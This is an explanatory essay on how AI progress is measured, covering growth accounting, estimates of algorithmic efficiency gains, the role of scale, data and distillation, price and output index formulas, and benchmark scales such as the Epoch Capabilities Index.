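The baseline combines people's improvement at their tasks with all other sources of productivity growth. In the US private business sector, total factor productivity (TFP) grew by 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023. The baseline was at most −0.1 percent a year, and machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Capital's income share averaged 0.35, so the machines' advantage contributed about 1.3 points a year to TFP growth.

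How much of this growth came from automation depends on the definition. Under one definition the answer is zero, because a firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same. The switch itself saves nothing, and the gains come later as the machine improves. Under the other, automation's contribution is the growth that would have been lost if machines had taken on no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving at the ones they already did. That is at least 87 percent of TFP growth. The automated tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing by 2023, instead of reaching 42 percent, and the tasks still done by people would have limited output.

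In the opposite case, where automation spreads but machines improve no faster than people, the equation leaves only the baseline, so all the growth disappears. Better machines and wider automation therefore each appear responsible for nearly all of the growth, and their shares add up to more than 180 percent.

The 87 percent comes from the March 2026 version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, which uses a σ of 0.3, and it depends heavily on that value. Automation's share falls to 57 percent with a σ of 0.1 and rises to 134 percent with a σ of 0.5. It can exceed 100 percent because productivity would have fallen without further automation. Their January version used 0.5 and reported the 134 percent as its main result. It gave 45 percent with no substitution between tasks. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, put the share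 at around half.

The data are also weak. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each decade. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, which is too small to support the main finding. Their evidence for limited substitution is better. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 to 3.0 percent. If computers could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen as they got cheaper.

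AI research may have weak links too. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) notes that computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Suppose models become infinitely productive at tasks that make up half of a laboratory's research costs, while everything else stays the same. Using Jones and Tonetti's formula, research output would rise by about a third with a σ of 0.3, double with 0.5 and rise eightfold with 0.75. With a σ of 1 or more, output would rise without limit. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and economic growth to assumptions about σ. Nobody seems to have measured σ for AI research.

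### Evidence that AI inputs interact

A better model may gain more from a larger budget partly because long tasks need many correct steps in a row. A model that gets 90 percent of steps right completes a 10-step task 35 percent of the time and a 20-step task 12 percent of the time. A model that gets 99 percent right completes them 90 and 82 percent of the time. A budget large enough for 20-step tasks therefore helps the second model much more. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory of firms that let AI carry out several steps in a row, and finds that improvements in AI quality raise productivity non-linearly.

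In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, too, newer models gained more from extra inference compute, which is why the trend in time horizons on hacking exercises was about 60 percent steeper at the larger token budget. If horizons had grown fourfold in a year on the smaller budget, they would have grown about ninefold on the larger one, and the benefit of having 20 times as many tokens would have more than doubled. Taking logarithms doesn't remove this interaction, because it appears in growth rates, so a Cobb–Douglas function with a fixed compute elasticity would fit these models badly.

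In tests, model and scaffold were sometimes complements and sometimes substitutes. They were complements on the harder GAIA questions, where Claude Opus 4.7 gained more from structured scaffolds than weaker Claude models did. They were substitutes in Gowda's scene-editing test, where a conventional program helped the smallest model far more than it helped Claude Fable 5.1, partly because Fable had little room to improve. Improvements to training can also interact, which makes it harder to explain what made a model better.

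### An experiment that would measure the interactions

A factorial experiment tests every combination of the inputs. Here it would cross an old and a new model with small and large search compute budgets and two levels of human help, using the same problems in all eight combinations. The results would form the kind of table that Lewontin wanted geneticists to study, which they call a norm of reaction. He noted that they could not obtain one for complex human traits, because nobody can raise the same person in several environments. An AI laboratory can run the same model in every setting if it has kept a copy.

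The problems must be new to both models. If the new model's training data include a solution that appeared after the old model's training ended, the difference between their results will partly reflect memory of that solution. Unpublished problems written after both models finished training would avoid this. The problems should also vary in difficulty, since those that every combination solves, or that none does, provide no information about interactions.

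Human help is the hardest input to control, because an expert who has watched one model attempt a problem will give the next one better advice. Each expert should therefore see a given problem with only one combination of inputs, chosen at random, and have a fixed time limit. The laboratory could also test a standard written hint, which it can repeat exactly, although this would measure only the value of that hint. It should spend the same number of engineering hours tuning the scaffold for each model. Otherwise the new model may look better only because engineers designed the scaffold around it.

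A large laboratory could afford such a test. One attempt at each of 100 problems in each of the eight combinations would cost at most $132,000, with a limit of $30 per attempt in half the combinations and $300 in the other half. Providing an hour of expert help per problem in four of the combinations, at $100 an hour, would add $40,000. Testing more than two budgets would cost more but would show at what budget each model stops improving.

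A hundred problems might still be too few to detect the interaction in logarithms. If we treat the four scores in the original example as independent, the interaction of 25 solutions has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 9 to 41, so the experiment would probably detect it. In logarithms, the interaction is a factor of 1.2 with an interval from about 0.5 to 2.7, which includes 1, the value for no interaction. Narrowing the interval enough to exclude 1 would take roughly 2,000 problems. Using the same problems in every combination should reduce that number, because differences in difficulty would largely cancel out.

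## Is a better model itself the product of more compute?

In the factorial test, the model is one input that a laboratory can swap, although the laboratory makes each new model from other inputs, mainly training compute, data, algorithms and its researchers' work. By most estimates, training compute has contributed more than better algorithms to past progress in language models. Some of the gains credited to algorithms also appeared only with a lot of compute.

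Model capability and compute overlapped in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run. Partway through, staff brought in a further-trained model that was better at least partly because of extra training compute.

### Algorithmic progress as a residual

Nobody can observe algorithmic progress directly, so researchers usually estimate it the way economists estimate TFP, as the growth in capability that training compute leaves unexplained. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* writes the conventional model as

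C = A · T

Here C is an index of capability (not inference compute, as in earlier equations), T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. If algorithms never improved, C would rise in proportion to T, so researchers can calculate A as C/T. For example, if a new model used 100 times the old model's training compute but performs as well as the old methods would have with 600 times, A has risen sixfold.

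Forecasters often multiply the factors together. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines annual growth factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms, and concludes that "effective compute" grows about tenfold a year. This assumes that an algorithm saves the same proportion of compute however large the training run is. Solow assumed the same neutrality when he multiplied the production function by a technology term, A.

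### The 22,000-fold estimate

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. The results measure loss, or how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. They then fitted a formula of this form:

loss = E + c₁ / (N · q_N)^α + c₂ / (D · q_D)^β

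N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that no model could avoid. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D. q_N and q_D measure how efficiently a model uses its parameters and data, so doubling q_D has the same effect as doubling the training text. The formula assumes that q_N and q_D each grow by a constant percentage each year.

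Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3). They calculated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2014 and 2023, though later papers often give that figure for 2012–2023, the period of the data. Small changes in the rate make a large difference over nine years. Halving every 8.4 months gives a factor of about 7,400, while halving every 14.3 months gives about 190 and every 4.5 months about 17 million. No pair of models in the data directly showed a gain as large as 22,000.

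Over the same nine years, training compute grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute thus accounts for 58 percent of the combined growth and algorithms for 42 percent. Ho and colleagues also compared particular pairs of models, using Shapley values to attribute 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in prediction to scaling and 5 to 40 percent to algorithms.

| Comparison | More parameters and data | Better algorithms |
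|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) to transformer (2018) | 79% | 21% |
| LSTM (2016) to GPT-3 | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% |

The third row looks odd because the transformer is the design behind today's language models and replaced the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. In the main formula, efficiency depends only on the date, so the invention of the transformer counts as two years of average progress. When Ho and colleagues gave transformers their own term, they estimated a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7.

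### Why the regression may be biased

Training compute and data have grown together for years, which makes their effects difficult to separate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year and training datasets about 2.5-fold. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, identified the further problem that laboratories choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are.

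Algorithms seem to differ a lot between laboratories. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that developers' own techniques could change the compute needed for a given capability by up to 61-fold, while the progress that all developers shared changed it by 7.5-fold. A formula in which efficiency depends only on the date leaves out these differences.

The resulting bias can go in either direction. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also use the most data, the regression attributes some of their algorithmic advantage to data and understates algorithmic progress. If a laboratory with good algorithms uses only a modest dataset because that is enough to beat its competitors, good results coincide with little data and the regression overstates algorithmic progress. In Whitfill's simulations, where the true rate of algorithmic progress was 45 percent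 a year, the estimate was 16.5 percent when the correlation between data and hidden algorithm quality was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5.

Whitfill has one piece of evidence that the published estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress is too high. The regression estimated the exponent β, which measures the response to more data, at about 0.04, but experiments that keep algorithms fixed estimate it at about 0.37. The rate is the yearly improvement divided by β, so underestimating β inflates the rate, by a factor of about nine on a first pass.

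Dividing the growth rate by nine would reduce 22,000 to about 3. That is almost certainly too low, because later experiments found a larger gain even in tiny models. Whitfill also notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Still, the correction shows that the regression alone can establish little.

### Estimates from model families

Comparing models of different sizes built with the same recipe gives a cleaner measure of what compute adds. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 tests to put many models on a single capability scale. They then measured how much capability rose with training compute within a family, using three families from Meta with four models each. With that slope, they could work out how much of the progress between families came from something other than compute.

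| Family used for the slope | Capability gained per unit of log compute | Estimated efficiency gain per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

Averaging the three slopes gives about sixfold a year. The LLaMA 3.1 models gained less from extra compute, so the same overall progress leaves a much larger residual. The researchers could not explain the lower slope and trusted the LLaMA estimate less. Most of the uncertainty about A comes from uncertainty about the response to compute, as in the worked example with an elasticity of 0.5 or 0.7.

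Their figures also imply a larger role for algorithms than the 2024 study found. The best models gained 0.55 points of capability a year. About 0.3 points of that gain, or 54 percent, would have come with no growth in compute, but the estimates range from 0.1 to 0.5 points, or 18 to 91 percent.

Estimates from other methods vary even more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the models that reach a given capability with the least compute, and finds gains of 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds data and model size fixed, and finds a gain of only 1.6-fold a year. The estimates differ partly because the first includes better data and post-training, while the second excludes any gain from data.

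Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the chosen level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimated that the compute needed halved every 7.7 months for 60 percent accuracy and every 0.67 months for 88 percent. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the evidence and gives a best guess of a tenfold gain in efficiency a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

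### Rebuilding the gains by experiment

An experiment avoids the selection problem because the researcher decides how much compute each algorithm gets. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain from its parts. They started with ablations, replacing one modern component of a small transformer at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

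Most of the components made little difference to efficiency. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from changing where the model rescales its internal values. A better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, gave a factor of 1.67, and a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44. Different schedules for the size of the optimiser's adjustments changed efficiency by less than 5 percent.

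Multiplying the separate gains, including the move from LSTM to transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the complete modern transformer with the LSTM, they found a 7.9-fold improvement. On a logarithmic scale, the separate gains add up to 149 percent of the joint gain. The researchers suggest that an old component performs worse in a modern model than it did among the parts it was designed for, so putting it back into a modern model exaggerates how much its replacement contributed.

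Some innovations, including better datasets, were too hard to test in models this small. Adding published estimates for them raises the total to about 76-fold, which still leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing factor by training LSTMs and transformers of many sizes. A scale-neutral improvement saves the same proportion of compute in every training run, while a scale-dependent one saves a larger proportion in larger runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives an example of each. Layer normalisation, which rescales a model's internal values, helped models of all sizes. Multi-query attention, which reduces memory use, seemed to offer little when researchers tested it on small models in 2019, but became important as models grew.

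The transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM depends strongly on scale. The transformer's loss above the unavoidable minimum fell in proportion to compute to the power −0.093, compared with −0.067 for the LSTM. To match an LSTM trained with compute T, a transformer therefore needs compute proportional to T^(0.067/0.093), or T^0.72. The gain is T divided by that amount, so it grows as T^0.28 and nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. It rose from about 8-fold to 29-fold within the tested range. Extrapolating the curves gives 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and about 350-fold at 2023 levels.

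The second scale-dependent change was in how developers divided compute between a larger model and more training text. An influential 2020 study recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. A 2022 study, known as Chinchilla after its model, showed that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Switching to the 2022 rule brings little benefit at the scales the 2020 study tested, but more at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this benefit from the published formulas. They assumed that developers had followed the 2020 rule and then switched to the 2022 one, which is uncertain for many models.

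| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 compute | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla's division between model and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All scale-neutral changes together | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The first two rows make up 88 percent of the reconstructed gain. For a small training run of 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might be 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law implies over ten years.

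The total is much less certain than it appears in the table because it depends on extrapolating results from small experiments across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction gives totals ranging from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, even if the curves still fit the loss at 10¹⁶ operations. In an earlier version of the paper, quoted in the forum post *I don’t think it helps support the idea that it’s data and not algorithms*, the total was 6,930-fold. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for 89 percent of it, so their share seems more stable than the total.

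But the 88 percent is a share of a total that leaves out improvements in data. If the remaining 6.5-fold gap between that total and Ho and colleagues' 22,000 came entirely from scale-neutral improvements, the share would fall to 72 percent. On the other hand, 88 percent may be too low. Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold from this design, and these gains grew with compute.

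### How progress can depend on the comparison

When an algorithm's advantage grows with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older algorithm it is compared with. A laboratory could train the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year, with more compute each time and no new ideas. Compared with LSTMs, its algorithmic efficiency would appear to grow by 63 percent a year, because each larger run increases the transformer's advantage. Compared with ordinary transformers, its efficiency would show no growth, because the advantage stays at twofold.

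Both calculations are correct, but only the second shows that the laboratory's methods have stopped improving. Using the first, the laboratory could report steady algorithmic progress for as long as it could afford larger runs.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme version of this dependence:

C = min(A, T) · T

Algorithms help here only as far as the available compute allows. The table uses invented numbers to compare the actual outcome with the one an accountant would infer from the conventional formula, A = C/T.

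| | Compute, T | True algorithms, A | Capability, min(A, T) · T | Inferred algorithms, C/T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Ten times better algorithms | 10 | 10,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Ten times more compute | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 |

In the second row, a real improvement in algorithms has no effect and the accountant misses it. In the third, the accountant finds tenfold algorithmic progress although nobody has invented anything. If compute stopped growing at 100, capability could never exceed 10,000, however good the algorithms became, whereas under C = A · T better algorithms could raise it without limit.

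The paper says the work of Gundlach and colleagues conclusively refutes the conventional model. That conclusion is fair for the move from LSTMs to transformers, where the slopes differ within the tested range, but the experiments can't show whether today's innovations behave the same way. The paper also offers another explanation for the pattern. Laboratories may have looked for algorithms that work well at large scale because they expected their compute to keep growing. With a fixed amount of compute, they might have found algorithms that made better use of small runs.

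### Better data

The 2024 regression counts better training data as algorithmic progress because it cannot separate the effect of learning more from the same text from the effect of training on better text. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data accounts for most of this progress. *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds this plausible, noting that developers have moved from barely filtered web pages to heavily processed text and spend billions of dollars on data.

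*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in September 2026, combined model designs from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data contributed more than better designs. The 2019 dataset had only about 9 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, while the newest was far larger and used trained filters to choose useful text.

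This seems to conflict with Gundlach and colleagues, who put the gain from data at no more than about threefold, based on earlier comparisons of web datasets. The choice of test may explain the difference, since text chosen to help with mathematics might greatly improve a model's mathematics without making it much better at predicting ordinary web pages. Performance on the task itself is the relevant measure for AI research results, so estimates based on loss may understate data's contribution.

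### Compute that the final training run leaves out

Researchers usually measure T as the compute used in a model's final training run, which can omit most of the compute behind the model. Distillation is the clearest case, because a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example cited by Epoch AI, kept 97 percent of the capability of its teacher, BERT, with only 3 percent of the training compute. Counting only final runs makes DistilBERT look about 30 times as efficient as BERT, because its total excludes the compute used to train BERT.

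But DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT, and training both took 103 percent of BERT's compute. If ten small models learned from the same teacher, each would take an average of 13 percent of BERT's compute, 3 percent for its own training plus a tenth of the teacher's. The growth in A therefore depends on how one allocates the teacher's compute. There is no objective rule for this, just as there is none for dividing a model's training compute between mathematics and customer service.

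Synthetic data creates the same problem when a large model writes text for another model to learn from. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excluded distilled models for this reason, but outsiders can't always identify them. Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's o3 learned partly from GPT-4.5.

Estimates of inference efficiency can also include gains that came from more training compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that developers can cut inference compute roughly tenfold by using 10 to 100 times more training compute, either through distillation or by training a small model for longer. *The Price of Progress* attributes a threefold annual fall in inference costs to algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts that rate but argues that distillation explains most of it, in which case some of the saving came from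 training larger teacher models.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that final training runs used only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If compute for experiments grows as fast as compute for final runs, omitting it doesn't bias the estimated growth of T, but it does hide the fact that laboratories used compute to find the improvements in A.

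The same applies to researchers' time. The paper assumes that research staff, experimental compute and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year. Counting research effort as an input with an elasticity of 1 would then leave no residual. But that elasticity comes from dividing efficiency growth by effort growth, which breaks Jorgenson and Griliches's rule about independent evidence.

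### What a residual called "the model" can contain

Testing an old and a new model on equal terms measures the gap between them. Working out how much each source contributed to that gap requires records and experiments that are rarely available to outsiders.

| Possible source of the gap | What would isolate it |
|---|---|
| A larger final training run | Models of several sizes trained with the same recipe |
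| Teacher models and synthetic data | Compute records for every model whose outputs went into training |
| Better human-written or filtered data | The old recipe trained on the new data |
| Scale-neutral algorithms | Old and new recipes trained on the same data at one size |
| Scale-dependent algorithms | The same comparison at several sizes |
| Experiments and research labour | Total research compute and staff hours, including failed projects |

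A laboratory could run several of these tests without retraining its largest models. Gundlach and colleagues completed their final experiments in three days on eight chips, so a large company could repeat them with thousands of times more compute. It would then have to extrapolate much less, and could also test the reasoning training and recent data that their study left out.

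## How do scale, weights and baseline change the answer?

A laboratory that ran all of these tests would still have to combine the results into one number to calculate a growth rate. So far, Y has been a count of solved problems, which gives a routine lemma the same weight as a famous conjecture. Economists face the same problem with national output, which combines unlike things such as haircuts and aircraft. They call it the index-number problem and have argued since the 19th century about how to choose the weights.

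Suppose, with invented numbers, that clients pay a laboratory to solve two kinds of problem.

| | Solved, year 1 | Price each, year 1 | Solved, year 2 | Price each, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 100 | $100 | 200 | $50 |
| Hard | 10 | $1,000 | 200 | $100 |

The number of routine solutions doubled, and the number of hard ones rose 20-fold. Étienne Laspeyres proposed valuing output at base-period (year-1) prices, which here gives a rise from $20,000 to $220,000, or 11-fold. Hermann Paasche used end-period prices, which give a rise from $6,000 to $30,000, or 5-fold. The Laspeyres figure is higher because hard solutions increased most in number and fell most in price, so year-1 prices give them more weight.

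The choice between year-1 and year-2 prices can determine whether there is any residual. If compute and labour together account for a factor of 4.9, as in the first worked example, the residual is 2.2 at year-1 prices but 1.0 at year-2 prices, which means no improvement in A.

Falling computer prices created the same difficulty for US statistics. Karl Whelan's *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data* (2000) calculated that the US economy grew in 1998 by 4.5 percent at 1995 prices, 18.8 percent at 1980 prices and 37.4 percent at 1970 prices.

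### Compromises between old and new weights

The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the other two, here √(11 × 5), or about 7.4. The Törnqvist index raises each item's growth factor to the power of its average share of total value over the two years. Hard problems made up 50 percent of the value in year 1 and 67 percent in year 2, an average of 58 percent, so the index is 2^0.42 × 20^0.58, or about 7.7.

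W. Erwin Diewert's *Exact and Superlative Index Numbers* (1976) gave a better reason for using these formulas than compromise. He asked which production functions each formula measures correctly, assuming producers choose the best mix at current prices. The Laspeyres formula is correct only for restrictive functions, such as one that combines goods in fixed proportions. The Fisher and Törnqvist formulas are each correct for a function flexible enough to approximate any smooth one with constant returns to scale. Diewert called such indexes superlative. They usually agree closely when prices and quantities change by a few percent, but the approximation is less reliable for changes as large as 20-fold.

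Statisticians can keep the changes small by chaining, which means calculating growth over each short period with current weights and multiplying the results. US national accounts have used a chained Fisher index since 1996. But chaining can introduce an error called drift. Suppose the laboratory's prices and output return to their year-1 levels in year 3. The Laspeyres calculation for that year uses year-2 prices, at which output falls from $30,000 to $6,000, a factor of 0.2. Multiplying this by the factor of 11 from year 1 to year 2 gives 2.2, so the chained index shows output more than doubling even though it is back at its year-1 level. A chained Fisher index correctly gives 1 here, though it can drift when prices and output pass through several different sets of values before returning.

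If the periods become infinitely short, the result is a Divisia index. Hulten's *Divisia Index Numbers* (1973) shows that such an index depends only on the start and end points, and not on the path between them, under two conditions. A function with constant returns must combine the different items into one total, and prices must stay proportional to each item's marginal contribution to that total. In research, the relative value of hard and routine results would therefore have to depend only on how many of each there were. If mathematical fashions changed that relative value along the way, two laboratories could start and finish with identical results and still report different growth.

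### Lamps, light and theorems

All these formulas compare the same items over time, which is a problem when better items replace old ones. Statisticians usually track the price of each lamp while it is on sale and then switch to its successor, so they can miss the improvement between the two. In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996), William Nordhaus instead measured the price of light itself, in lumen-hours. The average worker had to work about 5.4 hours to buy 1,000 lumen-hours from tallow candles in 1800, but less than half a second to buy the same amount from a compact fluorescent bulb in 1992. Over that period, conventional price indexes overstated the rise in the price of light roughly a thousandfold.

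Lumens work as a unit because people buy lamps mainly for their light, and light from a bulb can replace light from a candle. Some research questions have a similar unit. Mathematicians can measure progress on the Riemann hypothesis by the share of zeta-function zeros proven to satisfy it, and cryptographers can measure an attack by how many operations it saves. But there is no way to convert a share of zeros into a number of operations saved.

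Counting theorems or papers ignores differences in their value, and counting tokens measures an input to research, not its output. Binder's ranking could be used to weight problems by how often mathematicians mention them, but this would measure interest in a problem, not the value of its solution. The time an expert would need is probably the best general unit, since it applies in every field. But nobody knows how long an expert would have taken to solve an open problem, and a tedious result can take as long as an important one. Much of a theorem's value also depends on what people later do with it. Research therefore seems to have no unit of output comparable to the lumen for light, and reporting each kind of problem separately is safer than relying on one total.

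### One average price fall, or several

Weights also matter for AI prices, which are easier to observe than the value of theorems. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, prices fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest band of GPQA scores and 1.7-fold for those in the lowest. If a company uses high-scoring models for its hard questions and low-scoring ones for its easy questions, the average fall in the prices it pays depends on how much weight each kind of question gets.

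| Weight on hard questions | Weight on easy questions | Average annual price fall, weighted in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 2.3-fold |
| 50% | 50% | 7.3-fold |
| 90% | 10% | 23-fold |

Even with equal weights, the measured fall in cost depends on the formula. A company that spends $50 on each kind of question at the start of the year would pay about $31 in total for the same work a year later, a 3.2-fold fall. If it spends $50 on each at the end of the year, the same work would have cost $1,635 in total at the start, a 16-fold fall. The geometric mean of the two falls is again 7.3-fold.

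Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, applied a price index to the whole US AI sector. Like Nordhaus, they tried to hold constant what the buyer gets, by tracking the cheapest model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, at each level of test performance. The price per token fell 35-fold a year, but answers got 2.2 times longer each year, so the price of a comparable answer fell about 16-fold a year. For training, they used Ho and colleagues' estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year.

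| Growth in the US AI sector | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal compute spending | 145% | 142% |
| Physical compute | 212% | 214% |
| Inference output, quality-adjusted | 3,798% | 3,754% |
| Training output, quality-adjusted | 782% | 788% |
| Total AI output, quality-adjusted | 2,290% | 2,271% |

The totals are simple averages of the inference and training figures, because Korinek and McKelvey assumed that companies split compute equally between the two. With equal shares, a simple average is a Laspeyres index. A Fisher index of the same figures would show growth of about 1,750 percent a year, and a Paasche index about 1,340 percent. The gap between output and spending is very large under all three indexes, but only the Laspeyres index gives growth of "over 2,000 percent".

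Such growth makes two-year comparisons hard to interpret. Korinek and McKelvey also calculated an "AI GDP", which adds up revenue from AI services and subtracts costs such as electricity. At 2023 prices, it rose from $42 billion in 2023 to $31 trillion in 2025, about the size of the US economy. Nobody would have bought that much AI output at 2023 prices. At 2025 prices, AI GDP rose from about $0.3 billion to $251 billion over the same period.

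Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that better test scores may not translate into equal economic value. Their price index also omits the benefit of being able to buy a level of performance that was previously unavailable at any price, because a new level enters the index only in the month after it first appears.

In a growth account, adjusting an input for quality, as "effective" compute does, moves progress from the residual to that input. Suppose a laboratory's results rise 20-fold in a year, its compute follows these national trends, and its compute elasticity is 0.5. If we ignore labour, physical compute accounts for a factor of 1.8 and leaves a residual of 11, while quality-adjusted inference accounts for a factor of 6.2 and leaves a residual of 3.2.

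### The same gains on different scales

Using test scores avoids the need for prices, but we still have to decide how much each additional point is worth. According to the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, every six percentage points gained on METR's tasks correspond to about one doubling of the time horizon. The table uses this relationship to compare two invented gains, assuming that a score of 40 percent means a horizon of 15 minutes.

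| Scale | Gain from 40% to 58% | Gain from 76% to 88% | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 18 | 12 | 40% to 58% |
| Log-odds | 0.73 | 0.84 | 76% to 88% |
| Time horizon, hours added | 1.75 | 48 | 76% to 88% |
| Time horizon, doublings | 3 | 2 | 40% to 58% |

Log-odds, the same logit that Gundlach and colleagues used, give more weight to changes near 0 and 100 percent. They suit someone who cares about the ratio of successes to failures, while hours of time horizon suit someone who wants to know how long a task they can delegate. Even within the time horizon, the ranking of the gains reverses depending on whether one counts hours or doublings.

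The essay compares Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50 percent time horizon of 293 minutes, with its successor, Opus 4.6, which had one of 719 minutes. If capability is proportional to the time horizon, that one update added more capability than all AI progress before it. The same update is only 1.3 doublings of the time horizon.

The essay suggests that human completion times grow exponentially with difficulty, so an exponential rise in time horizons might reflect steady progress in ability. It also notes that METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as its outside testers on tasks from METR's code, so whether a task counts as a "two-hour task" depends on whose time is measured. A steep curve in hours is poor evidence that ability is growing exponentially, but the time horizon is still useful because an employer may care about hours more than ability.

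### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. It grew out of the *Rosetta Stone* method that Ho and colleagues used to estimate algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score it expects from a model on a benchmark, or standard test:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

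C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model scores 50 percent when C equals D. Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from a table of published and internal results. Tests shared by several models let it compare models that have no test in common, much as chess ratings can compare two players who have never met. Epoch AI then rescales the capabilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

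These two anchors are arbitrary, so GPT-5's 15 percent higher score doesn't mean it is 15 percent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, only differences between scores are meaningful, and a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. A model's score can also change slightly when Epoch AI adds data about other models. At the index's launch, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so a linear rise in the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

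The same ECI gain can also change test scores by very different amounts. In Epoch AI's example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI.

The claim that equal differences mean equal progress depends on the S-shaped curve in the formula. As the essay on scales argues, other curves could fit the data about as well but would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. The choice of benchmarks also works as a set of weights. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without changing any questions. They also found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one involving images, so adding software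 tests would favour Claude.

Some of the published scores come from different scaffolds and inference budgets, so part of a newer model's ECI gain may also come from those differences rather than from the model itself.

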